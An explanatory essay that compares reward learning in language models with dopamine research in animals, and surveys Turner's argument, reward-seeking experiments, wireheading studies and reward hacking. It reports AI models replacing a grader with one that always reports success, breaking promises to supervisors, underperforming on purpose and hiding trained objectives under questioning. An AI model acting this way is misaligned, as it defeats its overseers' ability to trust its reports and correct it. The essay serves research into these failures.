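The advantage is a prediction error of a kind, with the group's mean reward as the prediction. A rare success counts for more than a routine one, just as unexpected juice produces a larger burst than expected juice. When all eight answers succeed, the model learns nothing from them. (Dividing by the standard deviation has no counterpart in the basic TD error.)

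The training program then applies the advantage to every token, or piece of text, in the answer:

change in weights ∝ advantage × (direction that makes this token more likely)

The push is stronger for less probable tokens. In a correct answer, a token with a probability of 20% gets a push proportional to 1.73 × 0.8, or 1.38, and a token with a probability of 90% gets one proportional to 1.73 × 0.1, or 0.17.

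Unlike the dopamine signal, this error does not change over the course of an answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly for 500 tokens and then makes an arithmetic mistake. A TD error would stay near zero until the mistake and then turn negative, but GRPO gives all 500 sound tokens the same −0.58 as the mistake. GRPO also has no fading trace, so the first token of a very long answer gets the same advantage as the last. The model can still learn because, over many answers, sound steps appear more often in the correct ones.

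The language model also doesn't need to observe the reward. The training program calculates it after the answer has ended and adjusts the weights, and the next problem begins with no record of the score. A mouse, by contrast, tastes the water, and the burst of dopamine may affect its licking straight away, as in Hennig's model.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner concludes that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward signal for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and receive no signal.

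Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its network. It could now press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because training has strengthened its tendencies to deal with litter and has never strengthened a tendency to get the button pressed. A clever robot that cares about litter would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would teach it to press buttons instead of collecting litter.

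Turner argues that training agents for high reward need not make them seek it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

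Another objection comes from theorems that guarantee certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume that the learner tries everything, but a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon die. Turner points out that if the theorems applied to people, everybody would eventually seek out a drug on the other side of the world.

In November 2022, Turner replaced the essay's general claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it with a narrower one, that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This weakens the litter example somewhat, because an update can strengthen any circuit that would make the action more likely, including one that had little to do with choosing it. In September 2023, Turner added that the essay concerns *model-free policy gradients*, meaning policy-gradient methods that don't plan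 ahead. GRPO is one of these methods.

### Learners that track reward

That limit doesn't apply to planning agents. A chess program such as AlphaZero considers possible moves, estimates the chance of winning after each one and plays the move with the best estimate. Since winning is its reward, it chooses by predicted reward. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who previously studied dopamine and decision-making, thinks that any system capable enough to worry about will plan like this, and that Turner's essay therefore has little relevance to the systems that matter most. But AlphaZero only considers positions on the board. A planner can pursue the reward signal itself only if its model of the world includes the process that produces the signal.

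The writer Gwern Branwen objects that even model-free training, which does no planning, can produce a learner that tracks reward. Suppose a policy-gradient method trains a network to choose between two levers, of which only the left gives a reward, until it always chooses left. Training then stops, and the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever. A network with no memory keeps choosing left forever, as Turner would predict. Suppose instead that the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and that the reward often switches levers during training. When the reward moves after training, this network tries the wrong lever perhaps five times, then works out where the reward is and switches, although its weights stay fixed.

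Gwern's example shows that the training method doesn't determine what the trained network will do. But the example depends on the network receiving its rewards as input. A language model that answers a question in one go has no such input, though a coding agent that runs tests and gets the failures back as input has something close to it.

A model can also learn about reward by reading. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed this by giving a model documents about supposed biases of reward models and then training it to exploit some of them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Their documents described about 50 biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations at the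 end of an answer. The researchers left out five biases when they trained the model to prefer answers that exploited the others, but the model exploited those five as well. After further training to hide what it was doing, it almost never confessed under automated questioning.

Training never rewarded the five extra habits. The model had learned something more general, close to "do what reward models score highly", and filled in the details from what it had read. This fits Turner's account of reward, since rewarding answers that reward models score highly can strengthen a general tendency to seek high scores. But it also means we can't be confident that a model will learn only the specific behaviors that earned it reward. The researchers set out to create this objective, so the result shows that a model can have it, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

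### Reward-seeking in language models

Language models often cheat, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. Turner says this does not refute the essay, because finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from caring about the reward for passing. Reinforcement alone can produce the cheating. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports that when a model's grades for its own work determine its reward, it inflates the grades without becoming more accurate. The model needs no concept of reward to do this.

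Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022. The original essay argued that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner no longer endorses that argument.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a situation where the rewarded action differs from the intended one. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple one, in which the prompt asks for one kind of number but includes a field hinting that a different kind will earn the reward. The researchers tested *checkpoints*, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Late checkpoints followed the hint more than early ones did. They also followed fields called "score" or "grade",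 but not "cost" or "loss". A late checkpoint decoded the hint when the researchers wrote it in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that a human would review any violation, reasoning that the threat was probably a bluff.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, change a model's beliefs before testing it, because a hint in the prompt can look like a puzzle that the user wants solved. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how a model responds. If the two copies then behave differently,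 in line with the grader's supposed preferences, beliefs about the grader must be affecting their behavior.

The documents had to put the two authorities in conflict, because when they described only one, models often assumed that the others agreed with it. A model that cared only about its developers might then still have followed the grader.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its programming task without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which o3 checkpoints broke the promise.

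| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Tests of harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, gave similar results. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between the other authorities changed little. Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

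In the promise test, the late checkpoint comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because it usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. But the documents may have brought out some attachment to honesty in the model, since both sets reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint. The experiment establishes that beliefs about the grader came to matter far more during training, which is more than one would expect from Turner's example of the robot.

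The evidence on how training increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run, and the released o3 followed hints less often than the late checkpoint. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* also reports that when the researchers used the invented documents to teach Kimi K2.5 that high scores on a test would lead to its "unlearning", the model sometimes concluded that this had already happened and did badly on purpose. But there is some evidence from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model internally distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from harder ones, and did so more as training went on. Pushing its internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

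None of these experiments shows why a model cares about the grader. It may value approval for its own sake (*terminal* reward-seeking) or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals (*instrumental* reward-seeking). The Apollo team thinks current models are mostly terminal reward-seekers. The discussion of the toy environment is more tentative, because o3's reasoning there was so long and tangled that it could support almost any reading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

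Reward-seeking may be hard to train away, whatever the motive behind it. A model that correctly guesses the grader's criteria gets the same reward as one that simply does the right thing, so the learning rule receives no error signal that distinguishes the two.

### Units that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that language models have something similar to the neurons for value and prediction error described in brains. They looked at a model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and treated each position in the list as a neuron.

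To find "value neurons", researchers trained a small second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. They trained the probe with TD errors, using a final reward of 1 or 0. They then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least, and it worked about as well with less than 1% of its inputs left.

To find "dopamine neurons" in the model, the team split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from each break. They used the share of correct endings as the value at each break, and the change in value from one break to the next as the prediction error. They then trained a second probe to predict this error. One unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a mistake.

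The predictions were useful but only modestly accurate. Before the model began its answer, the value probe ranked a problem the model would solve above one it would not about 67% of the time. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62% of the time. For the errors, the correlation in one model averaged only 0.28 across layers. Even so, using the error probe to choose between possible next paragraphs gave an average accuracy of 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 66% for choosing at random.

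When value units making up 1% of a single layer were set to zero, accuracy on the same set fell from 75% to an average of 20%, but recall of facts barely changed. Switching off random units instead made almost no difference to accuracy. Xu and colleagues call these tests preliminary, partly because the chosen units may simply be ones with unusually large activity.

Even if the findings hold up, they don't show that the model wants reward. The researchers chose the units for their ability to predict correct answers, and a model can predict reward without wanting it. The units also seem to come mostly from earlier training. When the researchers ran the same search on a model before any reinforcement learning, the top 1% of units overlapped with those in two later versions by about 28%, against 0.5% by chance. Dopamine is important for learning because it changes the strength of connections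 between neurons, but the activity of the model's "dopamine neurons" does not change any weights. It would be better evidence of wanting if altering such units made the model give up something else to get a higher score from its grader.

### Drugs and the experience machine

Turner also uses humans as an example. Human brains learn partly by reinforcement, yet most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. Turner argues that people learn to care about particular things, such as their dogs, and can see that a life spent chasing reward would work against those things.

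Refusing drugs is weak evidence that a learner trained by reward need not pursue it. If a person has never taken heroin, its effects have had no chance to strengthen the habit of taking it, which fits Turner's point about exploration. But heroin also tends to ruin people's health and finances, so someone who cared only about total future reward might refuse it too. Refusals by people who have never tried a drug also reveal little about what they would do after trying it. Some patients with electrodes in their brains have stimulated themselves repeatedly.

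In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a better test: a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank believing it was all real. Using the machine would cause no hangover or debts, yet many people still say they would not plug in. This suggests they care about actually having friends or writing a novel, as well as about how these things feel.

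Herd thinks that people do pursue reward but are bad at it. On this view, when they imagine entering the machine, they picture the distress of the family they would leave behind so vividly that it outweighs a lifetime of pleasures. Familiarity may also matter. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, and many chose to stay.

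Much of this dispute depends on the difference between two kinds of planning that are easy to confuse. Suppose a mother now values leaving her children at −50, while forty years in the machine would give her a total reward of +1,000. She would enter if she planned by forecasting her future reward, but not if she judged the imagined future by her present values, even if past reward gave her those values. In Herd's explanation, people judge the scene by how it strikes them now, which is closer to the second kind of planning, so the explanation supports Turner's position more than it seems to.

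The machine is still an indirect test, because it offers pleasant experiences, and pleasure is not the same as dopamine or reward in the technical sense. Turner also admits that most people would probably rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

The analogy is also weak because Turner limited the argument to model-free methods, and brains are not purely model-free. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports recordings from two monkeys whose first choice usually led to one situation but occasionally to another. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, and to a lesser extent in the caudate (part of the striatum), combined the reward with the route that had led to it, as planning requires. People's refusals are therefore weak evidence of what model-free training alone produces.

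People and language models also learn about reward at different stages. A child grows attached to parents, friends and pets years before hearing of a reward system, so the child already has other things to care about besides reward itself. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward, graders and machines that chase high scores before reinforcement learning begins.

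## What happens when dopamine is driven directly

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats kept returning to the part of a box where an electrode had stimulated their brains. According to *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats*, they also let rats work for the current, for example by pressing a lever. Wireheading gets its name from experiments like these. The results did not show which part of the learning loop the current had replaced.

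### What the electrodes stimulated

An electrode excites whichever nearby fibres respond most easily. Olds and Milner placed electrodes in several parts of the brain, including the septal area, towards the front. Later researchers often used the medial forebrain bundle, a thick cable of fibres, because rats work hard and reliably for stimulation there. Dopamine fibres run through this bundle, so it was natural to assume the current excited them.

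The electrical stimulation probably didn't excite dopamine neurons directly, Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues explain in *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?* Dopamine fibres are thin and lack myelin, a fatty sheath, and it takes a strong current to excite them. Measurements of how fast the stimulated fibres conducted signals and how soon they could fire again pointed to fibres with myelin, which belong to other neurons.

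The current still raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, so those other neurons presumably excited the dopamine neurons. But *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* argues that brain stimulation can be rewarding without this step. Sugar water and electrical stimulation also compete with each other, and their rewarding effects add up, as if the current were a substitute for the sugar. The rats may therefore have been driving something closer to the reward r than to the dopamine error.

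### Using light to stimulate only dopamine neurons

Optogenetics made it possible to stimulate dopamine neurons selectively. An unexpected reward excites these neurons for about 200 milliseconds, but most earlier evidence that dopamine reinforces behaviour came from drugs and other treatments that act for minutes or longer. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) therefore also aimed to make the stimulation as short as a natural burst.

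Researchers gave mice a single 200-millisecond pulse of light in the ventral tegmental area each time they poked their noses into one of two holes. Four mice had a light-sensitive protein in about 91% of the dopamine neurons near the injection, and all four learned to poke that hole. Two more mice, whose brains the researchers could not examine, also learned. Four mice with the protein in only about 17% of those neurons did not learn, and neither did seven mice without it.

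Each day, after the first 20 pulses, the researchers raised the number of pokes needed for the next one. The six mice that had learned would make at most 4 to 20 pokes for a single pulse, averaged over the last few days. Earlier studies using electrodes in the hypothalamus had found limits of 5 to 25.

The mice did not poke the other hole more, and they kept poking the first hole for several days after the light had stopped. This suggests that they learned from the light, although dopamine also makes mice more active and could have increased poking directly, as in Hennig's model. An earlier group had found that 0.8 seconds of light was not enough to reinforce behaviour by itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that disappointment may have hidden the effect in the earlier group's mice, which had just stopped receiving food for the same action.

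The appeal of this stimulation may not wear off the way water's does as a thirsty animal drinks. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever for five seconds of light, and the researchers found no effect of satiety. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes an experiment, reported by Vincent Pascoli and colleagues in 2015, in which some mice, though not all, kept pressing for the light even when it came with a foot shock.

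*Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (Stauffer, Lak and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which two monkeys chose between pairs of pictures they had never seen before. Both pictures led to the same juice reward, but one also led to light on the dopamine neurons. After about ten trials, the monkeys preferred the picture that brought the light. Light on the other side of the brain, which had no light-sensitive neurons, did not affect their choices. In one monkey, the team also recorded dopamine neurons as the pictures appeared, and six of eight responded more to the picture that predicted both juice and light. The artificial burst thus produced a natural burst at an earlier cue, as TD learning requires.

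### Learning about a redundant cue

These results show that a burst of dopamine can reinforce behaviour, but the animals might also have learned something without the light. Kamin's blocking procedure removes most of that ordinary learning. Animals first learn that cue A predicts food, so they learn little about a new cue, X, when it is later added to A.

In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area during this second stage. The animals then learned about the redundant cue, an effect called unblocking, according to *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*. Shizgal and colleagues mention that stimulation in the same work also delayed extinction, so rats kept responding to a cue for longer after the sugar stopped.

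Extra prediction error explains both results better than a higher learning rate, which would have left X blocked and sped up extinction. However, Coddington and colleagues, who favour the learning-rate account, found that stimulation matched to the mice's natural dopamine responses did not teach them to respond to a cue as if it had gained value, while stronger stimulation did. Strong stimulation may therefore produce effects that dopamine does not normally have.

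### Does the light act as reward or as error?

The light could have caused unblocking either by acting as extra reward or by acting directly as a prediction error, and Steinberg's experiment doesn't show which. Suppose the food is worth 1, A fully predicts it, and the light contributes 0.5. If the light acts as extra reward, the rat gets 1.5 when it expected 1, so the error is 0.5. If the light acts directly as error, the food produces no error and the light adds 0.5, so the total is the same.

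Once an animal expects a reward, the reward no longer causes a prediction error. But if the light drives dopamine neurons after the brain has subtracted the prediction, the dopamine burst should persist even when the animal has learned to expect the light.

Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, wrote the two possibilities as equations. At the end of a trial, when no further reward is due, they become

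light as reward: δ = r + η − V

light as error: δ = (1 − η) × (r − V) + η

where η (eta), between 0 and 1, is the strength of the stimulation. In the first equation, η behaves just like r. In the second, the stimulation drowns out part of the natural error, and at full strength the error is always 1, whatever the animal expects.

The first experiment, with 15 rats, confirmed that light given only in the second stage unblocked learning. In the second experiment, the key group received light with the food in both stages, first when A came alone and then when A and X came together. If the light acted as a reward, these rats would have learned to expect it and A should have blocked X, whereas if it acted as a prediction error, they should still have learned about X.

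They did learn about X. In the final test, they spent about as much time at the food port during X as during an unblocked control cue. In each of three comparison groups, the share of time rats spent at the port was at least 10 percentage points lower during X than during the control cue. One of these groups lacked the light-sensitive protein, and another received the light between trials. The third received the light with food after the control cue. That cue was no more effective in this group than in the others, although one might expect it to be if light made food more rewarding.

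This was a clever way to separate the two accounts, although the four groups had only 36 rats in total. *Dopamine and learning*, a *Current Biology* commentary by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), accepts the conclusion that dopamine drives learning through prediction error rather than by making the reward seem better.

The prediction also depends on how strong the stimulation is. Setting the error to zero in the second equation gives

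V = r + η / (1 − η)

If r is 1 and η is 0.5, the value settles at 2, the animal stops learning, and A blocks X after all. If η is 0.9, the value settles only at 10, which could take hundreds of trials. The rats had about a hundred trials with A and light before X appeared. Their behaviour therefore suggests that the light replaced most of the natural error, or at least that the rats had not yet had time to adjust to it.

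Shizgal and colleagues had rats hold down a lever to earn stimulation over longer periods. The 26 rats working for electrical current and the 9 working for light on dopamine neurons worked at a steady rate, which for medium stimulation was well below their maximum. The rats therefore did not behave as if each burst delivered a fixed prediction error. Such an error would keep raising the value of holding down the lever, so even weak stimulation should eventually make a rat work as hard as it can.

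When rats worked for electrical current, dopamine release continued throughout in the two whose dopamine the team measured during the task. This counts against the possibility that the rats learned to predict the stimulation and that it therefore stopped causing a burst of dopamine. Peter Dayan suggested that the unstimulated dopamine neurons might fire less and so cancel the artificial burst. But these neurons can't reduce their firing by much, so many of them would have to stop firing to offset one strongly driven neuron.

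Carter, Cossette and colleagues (2023), in *Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?*, compared similar behaviour with simulations and concluded that the bursts acted more like rewards than errors. Their rats' effort was stable within a trial but drifted upwards over days and weeks. A compromise could explain both patterns if the light replaced most of the error but not all of it, and each burst changed the value only slightly. Carter's simulations support the reward explanation, however, and Usypchuk and colleagues think the answer may depend on whether the animal is learning about cues or working for the stimulation.

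### Learning that does not add value

Usypchuk's rats visited the food port during cue X, which suggests that they expected food, but not necessarily that X had become valuable in itself. The simplest TD learner stores a value for each cue but not which event the cue predicts, so a burst of dopamine can only raise or lower that value.

In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues report three experiments that separate expecting food from valuing a cue. To measure value, they tested whether rats would press a lever just to see or hear the cue. Rats normally do this for a cue that has come before food, even if they no longer want that food.

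In the first experiment, 16 rats learned that a visual cue, A, came before a sound, X. The researchers then added a new sound, C, to A, and used light to stimulate the dopamine neurons for one second as X began. They paired X with food only afterwards. The rats with light-sensitive neurons went to the food port more when they heard C than when they heard a control sound, so they had apparently linked C with X, and X with food. But they pressed a lever no more to hear C than to hear the control sound, although they did press to hear X.

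C was paired with stimulation only eight times, which may have been too few to give it value. The other two experiments used more pairings, and in both, the value and association explanations predicted different behaviour.

The second experiment relied on how rats learn pairs of cues. If a rat hears A followed by B about a dozen times, and B later comes to predict food, the rat will also go to the food port when it hears A. After 48 pairings, it does so less, perhaps because it has come to treat "B after A" as different from B alone. In the experiment, a dozen pairings with stimulation weakened the response to A, much as extra training does. If the burst had added value to A, the rats should have responded to A more.

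In the third experiment, sound A brought food only after a visual cue, and sound B only without it. Stimulation at the start of the sounds that followed the cue helped the rats learn both rules. After 280 pairings of the cue with this stimulation, the rats pressed no more for the cue than unstimulated controls did, though each group had only six rats.

The same kind of stimulation had some value to the animals, since they would press a lever to get it. Sharpe and colleagues also mention another study in which animals did press for cues that had been paired directly with stimulation many times, with no other obvious event. So what animals learn from a dopamine burst may depend on what else is happening at the time. The preference of Stauffer's monkeys is harder to explain without value, because they chose the picture that brought the light more often even though both pictures led to the same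 juice.

In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) asked why animals work for stimulation if it does not make cues valuable. They compared one second of light at 20 flashes a second, close to the natural firing rate during a prediction error, with one second at 50, which is more typical of self-stimulation experiments.

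Rats readily pressed for the slower-pulsing light when one press was enough to get it. When it took an average of five or ten presses, they did not work harder for it, although they did for food. Rats offered the faster-pulsing light worked about as hard for it as for food.

The rats had also learned that one sound came with food and another with stimulation. In the main test, the researchers played these sounds while both levers were present but gave no reward. A sound that brings a particular reward to mind should make a rat press the lever that used to provide it, while a sound with only general value should increase pressing on both levers. The food sound made rats press the food lever. The sound for the faster light made them press the stimulation lever, and the sound for the slower light did not significantly change pressing on either lever.

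In other rats, the slower light unblocked learning about a food cue. The team then made some of these rats ill after they ate that food. Those rats went to the port less in response to the cue, so they had learned which food it predicted. Millard and colleagues conclude that the slower light produces learning without acting as much of a reward, while animals seek the faster light for its own sake.

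Both rates produced about the same number of spikes, but the faster light produced them in a shorter time and released more dopamine in the accumbens. In three rats, a food pellet released more dopamine than the slower light did, with a peak about as high as the faster light's. This makes it less certain that the slower light is the natural one, even though it came closer to the neurons' normal firing rate.

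These findings limit what researchers can conclude when they use light in place of a natural reward, as Campbell's group did in its odour training. The light can start TD-like learning, but whether it acts more like r or like δ seems to depend on the task and the strength of the stimulation.

### Redish's model of addiction

Many addictive drugs raise dopamine, often for much longer than a prediction error does. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish proposed that drugs cause a rise in dopamine that learning can never cancel. On this theory, the prediction error never reaches zero, so the learner keeps raising the value of the actions that lead to the drug.

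Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 1 and adds an amount D = 0.5 through its effect on dopamine. The simplest approach is to add D to the error:

δ = r + D − V

The error reaches zero when V is 1.5. The drug is overvalued, but only by a fixed amount, as if its reward were 1.5. Adding to the error therefore doesn't make V grow endlessly if the prediction can still cancel the added amount.

Redish's model adds a floor:

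δ = whichever is larger, r + D − V or D

Once V passes 1, the first expression falls below 0.5, so the error stays at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further dose then raises V by 0.05, without limit.

| Trials | Value of food worth 1 | Value of drug, D simply added | Value of drug, error never below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
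| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

The two versions of the drug are identical for the first ten trials. Later, the value of the drug with the floor exceeds that of any food of fixed value. Punishment that arrives with the drug doesn't stop its value from rising. Suppose a dose causes harm that lowers r from 1 to −10. The first expression is now far below zero, but the floor keeps the error at 0.5, so the learner's value for the drug still increases. Pascoli's mice that kept pressing despite shocks fit the model, though it would need some difference between animals to explain why others stopped.

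The value can still fall if the learner repeats the action and no drug comes. D is then 0 and there is no floor, so a value of 5.48 drops below 1 in 17 trials. A person who stays away from the drug doesn't go through these trials and would keep the inflated value, which could contribute to relapse.

Blocking can test whether the error has a floor. Suppose an animal learns that cue A predicts cocaine, and then A and a new cue X are presented together before cocaine. If D is simply added, V(A) has already settled at 1.5, so the error is 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 and A blocks X. If the error can never fall below 0.5, X gains 0.05 on every trial and reaches a value of 1 after 20 trials. Under Redish's rule, one cue for cocaine should therefore never block another.

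Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking does occur with cocaine. The floor also implies that an animal can never learn that a dose of cocaine was smaller than expected. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) found that rats can, in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that the error never falls below D.

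Unlike Panlilio's rats, Usypchuk's kept learning about a new cue even though the light used to stimulate their dopamine neurons was the same in both stages, as Redish predicted for drugs. This may be because the light forces dopamine neurons to fire, whereas cocaine mainly slows the removal of dopamine they have already released. If the neurons respond less to an expected dose, they release less dopamine, and slowing its removal has a smaller effect. A drug also has effects that an animal can feel and learn to expect, much like the taste of food.

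Later models kept the drug's extra prediction error but stopped its learned value from growing without limit. Mokri and co-authors (2009) added a reward threshold that rises after long drug use. Subtracting such a threshold from the error could bring the error to zero even with the drug, which would allow blocking. A higher threshold also makes ordinary rewards count for less.

*Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Palod, Baths and colleagues, 2025) builds on a model in which the brain makes decisions at several levels, from general plans down to single movements. Each level learns partly from the values of the level above, and the drug adds D to the error at each level. These errors do reach zero, but the drug's value grows by D with each level down.

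Suppose food is worth 10 at every level, the drug is worth 8 at the top level after its harms are counted, and D is 3. Ignoring discounting, the drug is worth 11 one level down and 14 at the level below that. It is therefore worth less than food at the planning level but more than food at the levels closer to movement. This could explain why people keep taking a drug they rate as a poor choice. Redish's model can't represent this conflict because it gives the drug a single value. In Palod's simulations, steeper discounting increased drug-seeking at every level, because the harm came after the drug and so was given less weight.

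This version is compatible with the blocking results, but it is a simulation whose levels and D are assumptions. In December 2025, *Rethinking computational models of addiction* made a broader criticism, calling it "increasingly untenable" to assume that dopamine is both necessary and sufficient for addictive behaviour. It argues that such models leave out much of the psychological and social side of addiction, and are poor at predicting who will relapse or recover. Redish's more modest idea, that a drug can distort learning by adding to the error signal, remains plausible and still appears in current models, but the claim that this error can never be learned away has not held up for cocaine.

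## How artificial agents exploit or tamper with their reward

Cocaine can raise dopamine without the food or company that normally raises it. An artificial agent can likewise earn a high reward in a way that defeats its designer's purpose, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing. In other cases, a sensible measure receives false input, or the agent changes the process that produces the reward.

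### Goblins, buckets and replaced graders

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins remarkably often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation that a reward model built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of its answers to train newer models, which learned to do the same. The answers did contain what the reward model scored highly, but OpenAI had never wanted to reward mentions of goblins.

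In Tomato Watering, a small computer game for testing AI safety, the agent earns reward for tomato plants that appear watered. It can water them, or it can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. Counting watered plants is a reasonable way to measure the job, but using the bucket makes the count wrong.

*Reward tampering* is changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to solve programming contest problems. In one run, o3 replaced the program that graded its work with one that always reported success.

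Eating too many sweets resembles the goblin case. The tongue detects real sugar and the brain rewards it, but the eater may get far more sugar than they would choose on reflection. An electrode in the brain is more like the replaced grader, because the current produces the signal regardless of what the animal has tasted. Cocaine is also more like the replaced grader, because it interferes with the removal of dopamine.

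Artificial sweeteners are harder to classify. Sucralose is false input, like the bucket, if the tongue's job is to detect sugar, but if its job is only to detect sweetness, the input is true and sweetness is the wrong thing to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with machines. It treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalise an agent for interfering with its own sensors or memory. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A better reward model would have prevented the goblins, but a better set of contest problems would not have stopped o3 from replacing the grader.

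### How rarely a proxy is safe

A *proxy* is a reward function that stands in for the true one. Skalse and colleagues set out to define when it is safe to increase proxy reward. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π. A proxy is *hackable* if the agent could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

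A proxy reward is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Suppose you want a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and care about each room equally. If you reward it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which you would prefer. If you reward it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Leaving things out of a reward is therefore sometimes safe, as long as all the robot does is clean some set of rooms.

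Skalse and colleagues prove that this safety disappears when the agent can follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random. An unhackable proxy must then either give every policy the same expected reward, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This remains true even if the agent is restricted to policies close to the best one.

For example, a robot might have three possible policies: cleaning the whole house, cleaning half of it or doing nothing. The proxy reward is 1 for a completely clean house.

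| Policy | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole house | 10 | 1 |
| Clean half the house | 5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the whole house on 30% of days, otherwise do nothing | 3 | 0.3 |

With only the three basic policies, the proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it scores a half-clean house the same as a dirty one. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful proxy of this kind exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what the agent does. Once the robot can also choose at random, as in the last row, the proxy ranks a robot that usually does nothing above one that reliably cleans half the house.

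Partial credit fixes this only if cleaning half the house earns exactly 0.5, which makes the proxy equal to the true reward divided by ten. If it earns 0.4, a robot that cleans the whole house on 45% of days and nothing on the others averages 0.45 a day from the proxy, more than the 0.4 for cleaning half the house daily, but its true reward averages only 4.5 instead of 5.

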